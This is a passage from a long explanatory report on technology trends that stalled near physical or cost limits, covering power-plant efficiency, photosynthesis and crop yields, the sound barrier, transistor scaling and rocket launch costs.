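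For steam at 565 °C, the Curzon-Ahlborn formula gives an efficiency of 40 percent. The rates of heat flow cancel out of the formula, which helps explain why people kept deriving it. Johal and Jayannavar (2019), in *The many avatars of Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency*, trace it to 1929 and to two more derivations in the 1950s. They add that it gives a reasonable estimate for many real plants.

Esposito and colleagues point out that the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, so a forecaster would be wrong to take the agreement at 40 percent as proof that steam plants had met a second physical limit. Their table has clear exceptions to the formula. The British nuclear plant Sizewell B, for example, works between 581 K and 288 K and has an efficiency of 36 percent, while the formula gives 30 percent. For engines with small losses, they instead derive a range, which for West Thurrock is 32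 to 48 percent. By the rounded figures in their table, 6 of the 13 plants fall outside their ranges, possibly because those plants do not run at maximum power. An owner who pays for fuel has good reason to give up some power for efficiency. Apertet, Ouerdane and colleagues (2016), in *True nature of the Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency*, also argue that the formula is not universal and that it belongs to one particular kind of engine.

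### How gas turbines raised the temperature

The gas turbine got around the steel problem, even though it was worse than the steam turbine at the time. Williams (1988), in *Aeroderivative Turbines for Power*, called it "the weak sister of the steam turbine" because it was less efficient and needed high-quality fuel, but correctly expected it to transform the power industry.

In a steam plant, heat passes through the walls of the boiler tubes, so the metal must be at least as hot as the steam. A gas turbine burns its fuel directly in the compressed air that drives it, and engineers can keep the blades much cooler than the gas with internal air cooling and a heat-resistant coating. An early commercial gas turbine, installed at Neuchâtel in Switzerland in 1939, took in gas at about 540 °C and was 17.4 percent efficient, according to the engineer S. C. Gülen's article *Modern Gas Turbine Combined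 Cycle* (Turbomachinery International, 2013). Gülen's later paper *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects for Gas Turbine Development* gives inlet temperatures of 1,400 to 1,600 °C for the main classes of large turbine. The Carnot bound is 84 percent at 1,600 °C, compared with 64 percent for steam at 565 °C.

A gas turbine alone wastes much of this advantage, because its exhaust leaves at about 600 °C. A *combined-cycle* plant uses the exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine. If the gas turbine converts 41 percent of the fuel's energy, and the steam turbine converts 39 percent of the remaining 59 percent, the plant reaches 64 percent overall. The steam cycle runs at temperatures that ordinary boiler steels can withstand.

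*Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports that Siemens reached 60.75 percent efficiency at Irsching in Bavaria in May 2011, up from 58.5 percent for its previous generation. GE reached 62.22 percent at Bouchain in France in 2016. The latest combined-cycle record is 64.18 percent, set at Keadby 2 in England on 21 May 2024. Largue (2024), in *Siemens Energy sets world records at UK's Keadby 2 Power Station*, reports that Guinness World Records confirmed it. These figures somewhat overstate gas's advantage over coal, because turbine makers measure the fuel's energy without the heat that could be recovered by condensing water vapour in the exhaust, while Yeh and Rubin's coal figures include it. By Yeh and Rubin's method, the Keadby record would be about 58 percent, still far above any coal plant.

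The 2013 article doubted that plants could even approach 65 percent efficiency any time soon. Gülen reasoned that real turbines were already achieving about 75 percent of the ideal for their cycle, that most components were close to their own limits, and that hotter gas would produce more nitrogen oxides. Eleven years later, Keadby was within a percentage point of 65 percent. Gülen's later article gives a more useful breakdown of the losses in a gas turbine without the steam cycle. An advanced machine at 1,600 °C is 41.4 percent efficient. Eliminating every loss that engineers could in principle remove would raise that to 53.4 percent, with the largest gains in the parts that touch the hot gas. The cycle's ideal is 58.7 percent, but the remaining five points are lost in combustion and can't be recovered by redesigning the turbine.

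*Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* quotes Hartmut Spliethoff of the Technical University of Munich, who says 65 percent is still the usual figure for the most a thermal plant can achieve. The article also reports that a Reverion plant has already passed the Keadby record. Even a limit set by physical law applies only to the kind of machine the law describes. The Carnot limit doesn't apply to Reverion's fuel cells, because they turn chemical energy into electricity without first making heat.

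### The theoretical maximum for photosynthesis

Plants have a much lower ceiling. Zhu, Long and Ort calculated it for both main types of crop in their 2008 paper, *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy into biomass?* They followed the energy in sunlight from the leaf surface to the biomass and subtracted the smallest possible loss at each step. *C3 plants*, such as wheat, rice and barley, first fix carbon dioxide into a molecule with three carbon atoms, while *C4 plants*, such as maize and sugarcane, first fix it into one with four.

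| Step | Energy left, C3 | Energy left, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| After removing wavelengths that plants can't use | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| After reflection and light passing through the leaf | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| After surplus photon energy turns to heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| After making sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| After photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| After respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

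The loss in the fourth row occurs because a blue photon carries more energy than a red one but does no more work in the leaf. The largest proportional loss comes in the next step, making sugar. A C3 plant needs at least 8 photons to fix one molecule of carbon dioxide, and a C4 plant needs 12. The C4 plant uses the extra energy to concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, the enzyme that fixes it. The benefit appears in the next row. Rubisco also reacts with oxygen, and the plant uses energy and loses carbon undoing the result, a process called *photorespiration*. At 30 °C, this takes almost half of the energy a C3 plant has left, while the loss in a C4 plant is close to zero. Respiration, which powers growth and upkeep, takes at least another 30 percent in both.

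Like the Carnot bound, these maxima depend on conditions. The calculation assumes 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. More carbon dioxide suppresses photorespiration, and Zhu and colleagues found that the C4 advantage would disappear near 700 parts per million. The maxima also apply only to photosynthesis as plants carry it out. Solar panels convert more than 20 percent of the same sunlight into electricity. The 4.6 percent maximum is therefore a design-bound limit, although plants have used that design for a very long time.

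*Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, a 2026 review, cites a higher estimate of 12 percent for the most a plant could achieve. The review measures efficiency by the energy stored in glucose, so its figure probably corresponds to the 12.6 percent that a C3 plant has left before losses to photorespiration and respiration. If so, the estimates are consistent and differ only in which losses they include.

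The best field efficiencies are 2.4 percent for C3 plants and 3.4 percent for C4 plants, according to *Bio-Inspired Electricity Storage Alternatives to Support Massive Demand-Side Energy Generation*. This leaves headroom of a factor of about 1.9 for C3 and 1.8 for C4, slightly less than one doubling each. Ordinary crops reach about 2 and 3 percent under favorable conditions, according to *Improving crop yield potential*, and *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* puts the annual average for all the world's vegetation between 0.25 and 1 percent. Cold, drought and poor soil account for some of the difference, but plants also lose efficiency whenever the light changes. *Increased bundle‐sheath leakiness of CO2 during photosynthetic induction* found that in C4 plants the carbon dioxide pump and carbon fixation are poorly coordinated as photosynthesis starts up, so some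 of the concentrated carbon dioxide leaks away.

### Crop yield as a product of factors

A farmer harvests only part of a plant's biomass. *Improving Potato Stress Tolerance and Tuber Yield Under a Climate Change Scenario* sets out the standard way of splitting a crop's potential yield into its parts:

yield = sunlight × share captured × conversion efficiency × harvest index

The *harvest index* is the share of the biomass that ends up in the grain or tuber. Sunlight is fixed by the place and the season. The other factors are all fractions, so each has its own ceiling. Approximate values for a good modern wheat crop look like this:

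| Factor | Present value | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of light captured by the full-grown crop | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Conversion efficiency (best field value) | 2.4% | 4.6% | 1.9 |
| Harvest index | 0.5 | about 0.6 | 1.2 |

The harvest index can't approach 1, because the plant needs a stem to hold up the grain and leaves to feed it. Multiplying the three headrooms gives a factor of about 2.5, or 1.3 doublings, of which conversion efficiency accounts for about 0.9.

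Past growth in crop yields came mostly from sources other than more efficient photosynthesis. During the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, breeders produced short varieties of wheat and rice that put less of their biomass into straw and could carry heavier ears without falling over. Farmers gave them more fertilizer and water, which also helped the leaves cover the ground sooner. *Barley's Second Spring as a Model Organism for Chloroplast Research* notes that none of the large gains of that period came directly from changing photosynthesis. In wheat, the harvest index (the share of the plant's above-ground biomass that is grain) rose from roughly 0.35 to 0.5, a gain of more than 40 percent, and a further gain of that size is impossible.

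A technology trend can stall because one component is near its limit, even when the whole system is far from its own. Suppose that a crop's yield has been growing by 2 percent a year, and that half of this growth came from increases in the harvest index. When the harvest index reaches its ceiling, growth falls to 1 percent. If the other half came from fertilizer and farmers already apply as much as the crop can use, growth stops altogether, even though better photosynthesis could still double the yield. Steam plants stalled in the same way when their steel was near the highest temperature it could bear, although the plants had reached little more than half of their Carnot bound. In both cases, a forecaster could have judged the timing of the stall better from the headroom of the component supplying the growth than from the headroom of the whole system.

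### Evidence that yields have levelled off

Crop yields have tended to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013), in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, found that straight lines describe past trends adequately and criticized food projections that assume compound growth. When yields rise in a straight line, percentage growth falls every year even if there is no ceiling. If a yield rises by 0.1 tonnes per hectare each year, growth is 5 percent at 2 tonnes and 2.5 percent at 4 tonnes. A logistic curve with those same two growth rates would have a ceiling at 6 tonnes.

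A plateau is a stronger claim because the slope of the trend line has to change. Grassini and colleagues found that crop yields had plateaued or their growth had abruptly slowed in several places, including rice in eastern Asia and wheat in northwest Europe. The affected crops supply 31 percent of the world's rice, wheat and maize.

Some of these plateaus may be hard to distinguish from a run of bad years. *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* at first found that a line ending in a plateau fitted German farm yields of winter wheat and rye significantly better than a straight line, with breaks in 1999 and 1998 respectively. With data from 2013 and 2014 included, the advantage was no longer significant. This doesn't prove that German yields are still rising at the old rate, but fifteen years of apparent stagnation were too few to settle the matter with data this noisy.

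Distance to a ceiling does seem to help predict when crop yields will stall. *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk* compared actual yields of ten major crops with attainable yields from 1975 to 2010. Where the gap was closing ("ceiling pressure"), yields were more likely to stagnate afterwards. Ceiling pressure affected 84 percent of the rice area and 56 percent of the wheat area, while over 60 percent of the maize area showed steady growth in both actual and attainable yields. The informative ceiling here was attainable yield, which reflects existing varieties and farming methods, so it is much lower than the limit set by photosynthesis and can rise as breeders improve the crop. The correlation does not prove cause, since farm policy or a warming climate, for example, could also hold back yields where farmers already do well.

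### Attempts to raise conversion efficiency

The other factors are near their limits, so researchers have turned to photosynthesis itself. The 2026 review of synthetic biology describes three approaches, which are giving C3 plants a way to deal with photorespiration that uses less energy, converting them into C4 plants, and designing new ways of fixing carbon. The first two would raise the ceiling on efficiency as well as the efficiency plants achieve now. A C3 plant that lost nothing to photorespiration could in theory convert 8.8 percent of sunlight, more than a C4 plant, because it would not use energy to run the pump.

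Field results so far are promising but few. In 2019 South and colleagues reported that tobacco plants engineered with a shortcut for photorespiration produced about 40 percent more biomass than ordinary ones. Tobacco is convenient for genetic experiments, but extra leaf and stem need not mean extra grain in a food crop. Another approach targets the way leaves protect themselves in bright sun by turning surplus light into heat, which they keep doing for some minutes after they are shaded. De Souza and colleagues engineered soybean plants to stop sooner, and in a 2020 trial seed yield rose by about a quarter on average. The following season's trial showed no significant gain.

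The review also repeats an estimate that a 10 percent rise in photosynthetic efficiency would increase yields by 50 percent. The yield formula gives only 10 percent, unless the plant also captures more light or puts more of its biomass into the grain. A reliable 10 percent would still be valuable in regions where yields have stopped rising, and it would take up only about a seventh of the doubling that C3 crops have left.

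## The sound barrier and the atomic scale of transistors

Efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent, but aircraft speed and the number of transistors on a chip have no such maximum. Both still reached a point where new physical effects became important. Air behaves differently near the speed of sound, and electrons leak through an insulator only a few atoms thick. Engineers knew about both effects years before they mattered commercially, so these cases are a fair test of how much such knowledge helps a forecaster.

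### Why drag rises near the speed of sound

A moving wing pushes on the air in front of it, and the change in pressure travels ahead at the speed of sound, which gives the air time to move aside. Sound travels at about 760 mph at sea level and 660 mph in the cold air where airliners cruise. An aircraft's *Mach number* is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so some of it may be moving faster than sound when the aircraft is only at Mach 0.8. This supersonic flow ends in a *shock wave*, an abrupt jump in pressure, which wastes energy as heat and can make the air behind it break away from the wing. The drag coefficient, which measures drag after allowing for speed, size and air density, can rise to more than ten times its low-speed value. It peaks near Mach 1 and falls beyond about Mach 1.2.

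American engineers first measured this effect in 1918. Aircraft typically flew at less than 125 mph, but their propeller tips were already moving at close to the speed of sound, so Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales of the Army built a wind tunnel that reached 465 mph. According to NASA's history of the research, they found that above a "critical speed", lift dropped and drag rose. This speed was 350 mph for one wing section at a steep angle. Thinner sections had a higher critical speed.

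The speed at which drag starts to climb therefore depends on the design, and later engineers raised it further by sweeping wings backwards. A swept wing responds mainly to the part of the airflow that crosses it at right angles, and the Mach number of that part is the aircraft's Mach number times the cosine of the sweep angle. At Mach 0.85, a wing swept back 35 degrees behaves roughly like a straight wing at Mach 0.70.

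### The fuel cost of flying faster

According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, airliner cruising speed doubled between the Ford Tri-Motor and the Douglas DC-3, nearly doubled again with the last piston airliners, and levelled off with the jets at about 570 mph, or Mach 0.85. Fuel efficiency kept improving afterwards.

Fuel also explains why speed levelled off there. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so an aircraft's drag is its weight divided by its *lift-to-drag ratio*. The energy needed to push the aircraft along is drag times distance. Allowing for the energy that the engines waste,

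fuel per kilometre = weight / (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency × energy per kilogram of fuel)

Speed matters in the formula only through its effect on the two ratios. Below the drag rise, a faster aircraft can keep its lift-to-drag ratio by flying higher, in thinner air, and its jet engines become more efficient. Going faster then uses little extra fuel, and the airline gets more flights out of each aircraft and crew. Above the drag rise, fuel use jumps. The cheapest speed for an airline is therefore just below the steep part of the drag rise, which for swept-wing jets is around Mach 0.8 to 0.85.

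Wikipedia's *Supersonic transport* puts the lift-to-drag ratio at supersonic speeds at about half the subsonic value. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that cruised at twice the speed of sound, did slightly worse than that. In round numbers, it compares with an early Boeing 747 as follows:

| In cruise | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Typical weight | 140 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
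| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| Engine efficiency | 40% | 33% |
| Fuel per kilometre | 11 kg | 12 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 400 |
| Fuel per seat per 100 km | 14 litres | 4 litres |

Concorde and the 747 burned about the same amount of fuel per kilometre, but the 747 carried four times as many people. Concorde's engines were more efficient, because jets do well at high speed, but its poor lift-to-drag ratio meant it needed more fuel. The extra fuel made it heavier, which increased the fuel it needed further. At take-off, fuel made up about half of Concorde's weight. Designers of supersonic military aircraft had the same difficulty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A-11 Blazes New Heights in Aircraft Performance* describes the load and range of such aircraft as extremely sensitive to weight, drag and fuel consumption, so small errors in predicting these lead to large errors in predicting load and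 range.

An airline can't avoid the penalty by flying only a little faster, because according to Wikipedia it is worst near Mach 1, where an aircraft needs twice the thrust to travel at about the same speed. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser to airlines, which was to fly at up to Mach 0.98. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped the project the next year and developed the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85.

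### Military aircraft and Concorde

The phrase "sound barrier" dates from 1935, when the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed a reporter a graph of wing drag and remarked that it shot up "like a barrier against higher speed", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mach 1 Assaulting the Barrier*. Some engineers feared that the barrier was absolute. Calculations seemed to predict infinite drag at Mach 1, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight*.

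The standard correction for fast airflow at the time multiplied the pressures on a wing by 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the Mach number. This factor goes to infinity as M approaches 1, but the formula holds only while all the air around the wing is slower than sound, so it fails before M reaches 1. The infinity was a fault in the theory, and rifle bullets had already been supersonic for decades. A forecaster who took it literally would have predicted a false ceiling, even though that ceiling was derived from physics and independent of the trend.

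The rocket-powered Bell X-1 reached Mach 1.06 on 14 October 1947, and fighters were flying at Mach 2 by the late 1950s. Air forces could afford it, partly because a fighter usually needs its top speed only for minutes. Military speeds then levelled off too. The official speed record for a jet aircraft, just under 2,200 mph, has belonged to the American SR-71 spy plane since 1976. One reason is heat. Air brought to rest against an aircraft's nose has an absolute temperature of

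T × (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air, about 217 K at cruising height. This gives 117 °C at Mach 2 and 335 °C at Mach 3. Aluminium can stand the first temperature but not the second, so Concorde's designers stayed near Mach 2, while the SR-71 needed titanium. Anti-aircraft missiles also made extra speed less useful. In National Academies' *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992), a review of possible future airliners, only speeds up to Mach 3.2 looked feasible, and lower ones made better economic sense.

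Concorde was a technical success but a commercial failure. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026), halved the flying time between New York and London. But only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them, and the British and French governments had paid to develop it.

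Noise is a rival explanation for the failure. The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft reach the ground as a loud double bang called a *sonic boom*. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that the US government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months in 1964 to see how people would react. They objected strongly, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

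The ban can't be the whole explanation. Congress had stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner two years earlier, and Concorde attracted only two airlines even though it could legally fly supersonic over the Atlantic. But the ban probably made the cost problem worse, because a manufacturer that can sell aircraft only for ocean routes must spread its development costs over fewer sales. The sound barrier was a cost barrier (a regime barrier), and public objections to noise added to the cost.

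### Could engineers have named the speed in advance?

By the mid-1930s, most of the information needed to estimate the ceiling on aircraft speed was available. Drag rose sharply above about 80 percent of the speed of sound, or about 530 mph at cruising height, according to HistoryNet. In 1934 John Stack of the US government's aeronautics laboratory explained why.

In 1936 the new DC-3 cruised at nearly 200 mph, about twice the speed of the Tri-Motor ten years earlier. Speed could therefore increase by a factor of 530/200, or 1.4 doublings, before airliners met the drag rise. At ten years per doubling, they would reach it in about 1950. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952 at close to 500 mph, and the Boeing 707 reached the modern cruising speed in 1958. The estimate is very good for a calculation that needs three numbers and no knowledge of the jet engine.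 But it benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in 1936 also had reason to expect propellers to reach their limit first, and might have predicted an earlier stall.

People could not predict from the same knowledge what would happen at the barrier. In the early 1930s George Lewis, the research director at the same laboratory's parent agency, worried that aircraft might never exceed 500 mph in ordinary service, as HistoryNet reports. Thirty years later, the manufacturer Douglas made the opposite error. AirVectors recounts that in 1961 the company published a design for a Mach 3 airliner, thought it could be flying by 1970, and forecast a market for hundreds. Douglas knew about the drag rise but misjudged what airlines would pay to get past it, a mistake that aerodynamics alone could not have corrected.

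### Supersonic airliners in 2026

The American ban may soon end, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in mid-2026 to replace the speed limit with a noise limit. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would let a civil aircraft fly faster than sound over land if its boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The FAA has to finish the noise standards by June 2027. It does not expect this rule alone to lead anyone to apply to certify an airliner, because it has not yet settled noise limits for take-off and landing. The agency planned to propose a second rule later in the year, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). A bill in Congress would also require the FAA to allow flights whose boom doesn't reach the ground.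 The bill was waiting for the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

Aircraft can meet the proposed limit through *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground, which bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this with a small test jet in February 2025. But the technique works only while the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at the ground. In still air under standard conditions, that speed is about 760 mph, compared with 660 mph at cruising altitude, so the aircraft is limited to about Mach 1.15. Airliners over land would be about 35 percent faster than today's, but would fly in the range where drag is worst for the speed gained. The proposal would therefore remove the legal barrier without making supersonic flight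 much cheaper.

NASA is working on a different solution, the experimental X-59, whose shape should soften the boom to a "thump". AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) shows the aircraft on a test flight in March 2026. A softer boom could allow higher speeds over land, but the FAA's proposal has no exemption for quieter booms above its limit, and the FAA does not expect an international standard for them before 2031.

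The most advanced supersonic airliner project is Boom's Overture. Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 60 to 80 seats, a speed of Mach 1.7, and 130 orders and pre-orders. The company has been aiming for first deliveries in 2029, but the chief executive of United Airlines, one of its customers, said in October 2026 that the aircraft would take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

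Boom is developing its own engine, after Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other manufacturers declined to join. Aviation Week's *Boom Fires Up First Superpower Engine Core Prototype* (2026) reports that the company first ran a prototype of the engine's core in November. InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026) adds that the core will go first into gas turbines that power AI data centers, and that Boom hopes to test a complete engine in mid-2027. Boom's founder said that profits from the turbines would pay for the airliner, according to Aerospace America. Overture is slower than Concorde and depends on another product for funding, which suggests that cost is still the main obstacle.

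### How Dennard scaling worked

The transistors on a chip are switches. A voltage on a transistor's *gate* lets current flow through a channel of silicon, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. Their result, known as *Dennard scaling*, guided the chip industry for thirty years.

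Each time a transistor switches, it has to charge its gate, so the power it uses is

power = C × V² × f

where C is the gate's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second, which depends on the chip's clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old value. Each transistor then takes up half the area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, and the capacitance falls to 0.7. What happens to the heat depends on the voltage:

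| Change in one generation | Voltage falls (Dennard scaling) | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Voltage | ×0.7 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Clock speed | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Power per transistor | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×0.7 |
| Heat per unit of area | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

Under Dennard scaling, each step gave engineers twice as many transistors and a faster clock with no extra heat. With the voltage fixed, the same step doubles the heat. Three steps would multiply it by eight, more than any ordinary fan can remove. If manufacturers also hold the clock steady, heat grows slowly enough to manage with better design, such as switching off idle parts of the chip.

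### Leakage and the end of falling voltages

According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), Dennard scaling ended because manufacturers struggled to reduce the voltage below 1 volt and because the insulating layer leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

The voltage limit comes from heat. A transistor turns on when its gate passes a threshold voltage, but even below the threshold some electrons have enough thermal energy to leak across. At room temperature, cutting this leakage tenfold requires raising the threshold by at least 0.06 volts, and real transistors need somewhat more. If a transistor needs 0.08 volts, lowering its threshold by 0.16 volts lets through a hundred times as much current. Engineers can't keep lowering the supply voltage unless they also lower the threshold, and on a chip with hundreds of millions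 of transistors the added leakage soon wastes as much power as the lower voltage saves. This law-based limit applies only to switches that work by holding back electrons with thermal energy, and it is lower on a colder chip.

The insulating layer had to get thinner with everything else, so that the gate kept control of the channel. It was silicon dioxide, in effect glass. Electrons can pass straight through a thin enough insulator, a quantum effect called *tunnelling*, and the current grows about tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres (nm) that engineers take off. The spacing of a silicon crystal, the length after which its pattern of atoms repeats, is 0.54 nm, and it makes a useful yardstick for the layers in Intel's processors:

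| Year | Thickness of insulating layer | In silicon lattice spacings |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2.0 nm | 3.7 |
| 2001 | 1.5 nm | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 1.2 nm | 2.2 |
| 2005 | 1.2 nm | 2.2 |

Clock speeds stalled at about the same time. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 MHz in 1993 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, almost six doublings in eleven years. Over the next twenty years they gained less than one more doubling, reaching 6.2 GHz only in short bursts. The Shape of Code dates the end of the rise to 2007, though Intel had cancelled its 4 GHz chip in 2004. Like the sound barrier, the limit on clock speed is one of cost. Enthusiasts have passed 9 GHz by cooling processors with liquid helium, but hardly anyone else would pay to do that.

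The industry anticipated these limits. In the late 1990s, three Intel engineers, Thompson, Packan and Bohr, calculated in *MOS Scaling* that tunnelling would put a fundamental limit on silicon dioxide layers, and they proposed using a different insulator. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum comment on the period, argues that people in the industry knew the limits well but were much less certain that anyone would find a way round them. According to the comment, contributors working on the 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap concluded that chip making could hit a "Red Brick Wall" of unsolved problems as early as 2003.

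That date was almost exactly right for the insulating layer. But the same roadmap projected that clock speed, which would be affected most when the established method stopped working, would keep rising, to nearly 7 GHz in 2007 and nearly 29 GHz in 2016.

### Why transistor counts kept rising

In 2007, Intel replaced the silicon dioxide with an insulator based on hafnium. A gate's control over the channel depends on the insulating layer's thickness divided by its *dielectric constant*, a property of the material that is about five times as high for hafnium oxide as for silicon dioxide. A gate therefore controls the channel as well through 3 nm of hafnium oxide as it would through 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide, but electrons have to tunnel through the full 3 nm. The limit on the insulating layer had been design-bound. Transistors went on shrinking, but clock speeds didn't recover because the new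 material didn't change the thermal limit on voltage.

Manufacturers then changed the transistor's shape. From about 2011 they made the channel a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides, which reduces leakage more than a gate on top does. The newest transistors use a stack of thin silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Samsung began making them in 2022, and Intel and TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, followed in 2025. Flash memory cells had become too small to hold charge reliably, so manufacturers made them larger again and stacked them, at first in 24 layers and now in more than 300.

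A processor that Intel sold in 2004 had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has about 130 million. Density doubled nearly seven times in those twenty years, or once every 2.9 years, while clock speed less than doubled.

Clock speed and transistor density had risen together for decades, but the same limit stalled only clock speed. A chip's power use depends on the square of its voltage, so a fixed voltage restricts how fast the chip can switch without overheating. The number of transistors per square millimetre depends on their size and the number of layers, not directly on voltage. A forecaster who learns of a limit should therefore list what determines the measure being forecast and check whether the limited quantity is on the list. In 2001 this check would have cast doubt on 29 GHz clocks, though it could not have shown that hafnium would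 work.

### Node names and current roadmaps

Chip makers name each generation of their process, or *node*, after a length, such as "3 nanometres". Until the 1990s this was roughly the length of a transistor's gate. Each new name was about 0.7 times the last, because shrinking a transistor's length and width to 0.7 times their previous size doubles the density. When manufacturers began to gain density and performance in other ways, they kept multiplying the name by 0.7, and the name no longer matched any length on the chip. On a "3-nanometre" chip, neighbouring gates are about 48 nm apart and the finest wires about 23 nm apart. The gates themselves are around 15 nm long, or 28 lattice spacings.

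Treating process names as lengths overstates past progress and makes the atomic limit seem closer than it is. Intel's 2004 processor came from a 90 nm process and Blackwell from a 4 nm one, which would imply a 500-fold rise in density. The actual rise was about 120-fold. A true length of 2 nm would be less than four lattice spacings, but the gates on a "2-nanometre" chip are several times longer than that.

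Transistors are still near a real limit, because electrons tunnel along the channel of a switched-off transistor when its gate is shorter than about 5 nm. A 15 nm gate could shrink by a factor of three, or 1.6 halvings, before reaching that length. In recent editions of the industry's roadmap, gate length is projected to stop well short of this, settling at 12 nm from about 2028. Most of the later growth in density is projected to come from stacking transistors on top of one another. The Belgian research centre imec expects the first such stacks in the early 2030s.

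Transistor density is already growing more slowly. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025, and its 2025 roadmap schedules the next full generation, A14, for 2028, with at least 20 percent more logic transistors in the same area. A gain of only 20 percent would mean that density is doubling about every eleven years. The wires and the cost of printing finer patterns contribute to the slowdown, as well as gate length. Manufacturers partly compensate by joining several chips in one package.

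The average also combines parts of the chip that have shrunk at different rates. Processors keep the data they need most often in small blocks of fast memory, and each memory cell has six transistors. TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits about 60 percent more logic into a given area than its 5-nanometre process, but in the most widely used version the memory cell is still 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as in the 5-nanometre process. AMD responded by making extra memory on a separate chip, with an older and cheaper process, and bonding it to the processor.

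## Slowdowns far from any physical limit

Some technologies have stalled or got worse far from any physical limit, unlike steam plants, airliners and processor clocks, which stalled near limits that engineers could calculate. The cost of reaching orbit barely changed for decades, even though it was more than a thousand times the cost of the propellant. American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them, and for sixty years drug companies got steadily fewer new medicines for each dollar of research. Launch costs later began to fall again, but American nuclear costs did not.

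### Launch costs and the price of propellant

Putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, takes about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. A rocket needs much more, because it spends most of its energy accelerating its own propellant. SpaceX's Falcon 9 can lift up to 22.8 tonnes and burns about 500 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen, which cost roughly $250,000. The propellant therefore costs about $11 per kilogram of payload, a reasonable cost floor for chemical rockets.

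Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, collected launch costs in 2018 dollars. Set against that floor, they look like this:

| Rocket (first launch) | Cost per kg | Multiple of propellant cost | Halvings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V (1968) | $5,200 | 470 | 8.9 |
| Average, 1970–2000 | $18,500 | 1,700 | 10.7 |
| Space shuttle (1981) | $61,700 | 5,600 | 12.5 |
| Falcon 9 (2010) | $2,700 | 250 | 7.9 |

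The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the shuttle's figure spreads the cost of the whole program over its flights, while the Falcon's is an advertised price. But no accounting choice could explain a thousandfold gap between the cost of a launch and the cost of its propellant.

Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, found a similar stall in data on 4,405 launches. They estimated that the average cost of building and flying a rocket, excluding development, fell from $87,000 per kilogram in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s, in 2024 dollars, and then did not fall further until the early 1990s. When a trend has stopped, its implied ceiling (here a floor) is its present value, so a curve fitted in 1990 would have put the floor more than a thousand times too high.

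Jones blames institutions for most of the stall. Early rockets descended from missiles, which engineers had designed for performance rather than low cost. The main customers were governments that cared more about reliability than price. The shuttle was reusable, but its launch operations needed about 10,000 contractors, and it flew too rarely to spread their cost over many launches. Jones also blames the American launch monopoly, United Launch Alliance, which was created by a merger in 2006. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) calls this a "merger-to-monopoly". Because of its date, the merger can explain only the last few years of the stall.

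### What reuse did and did not do

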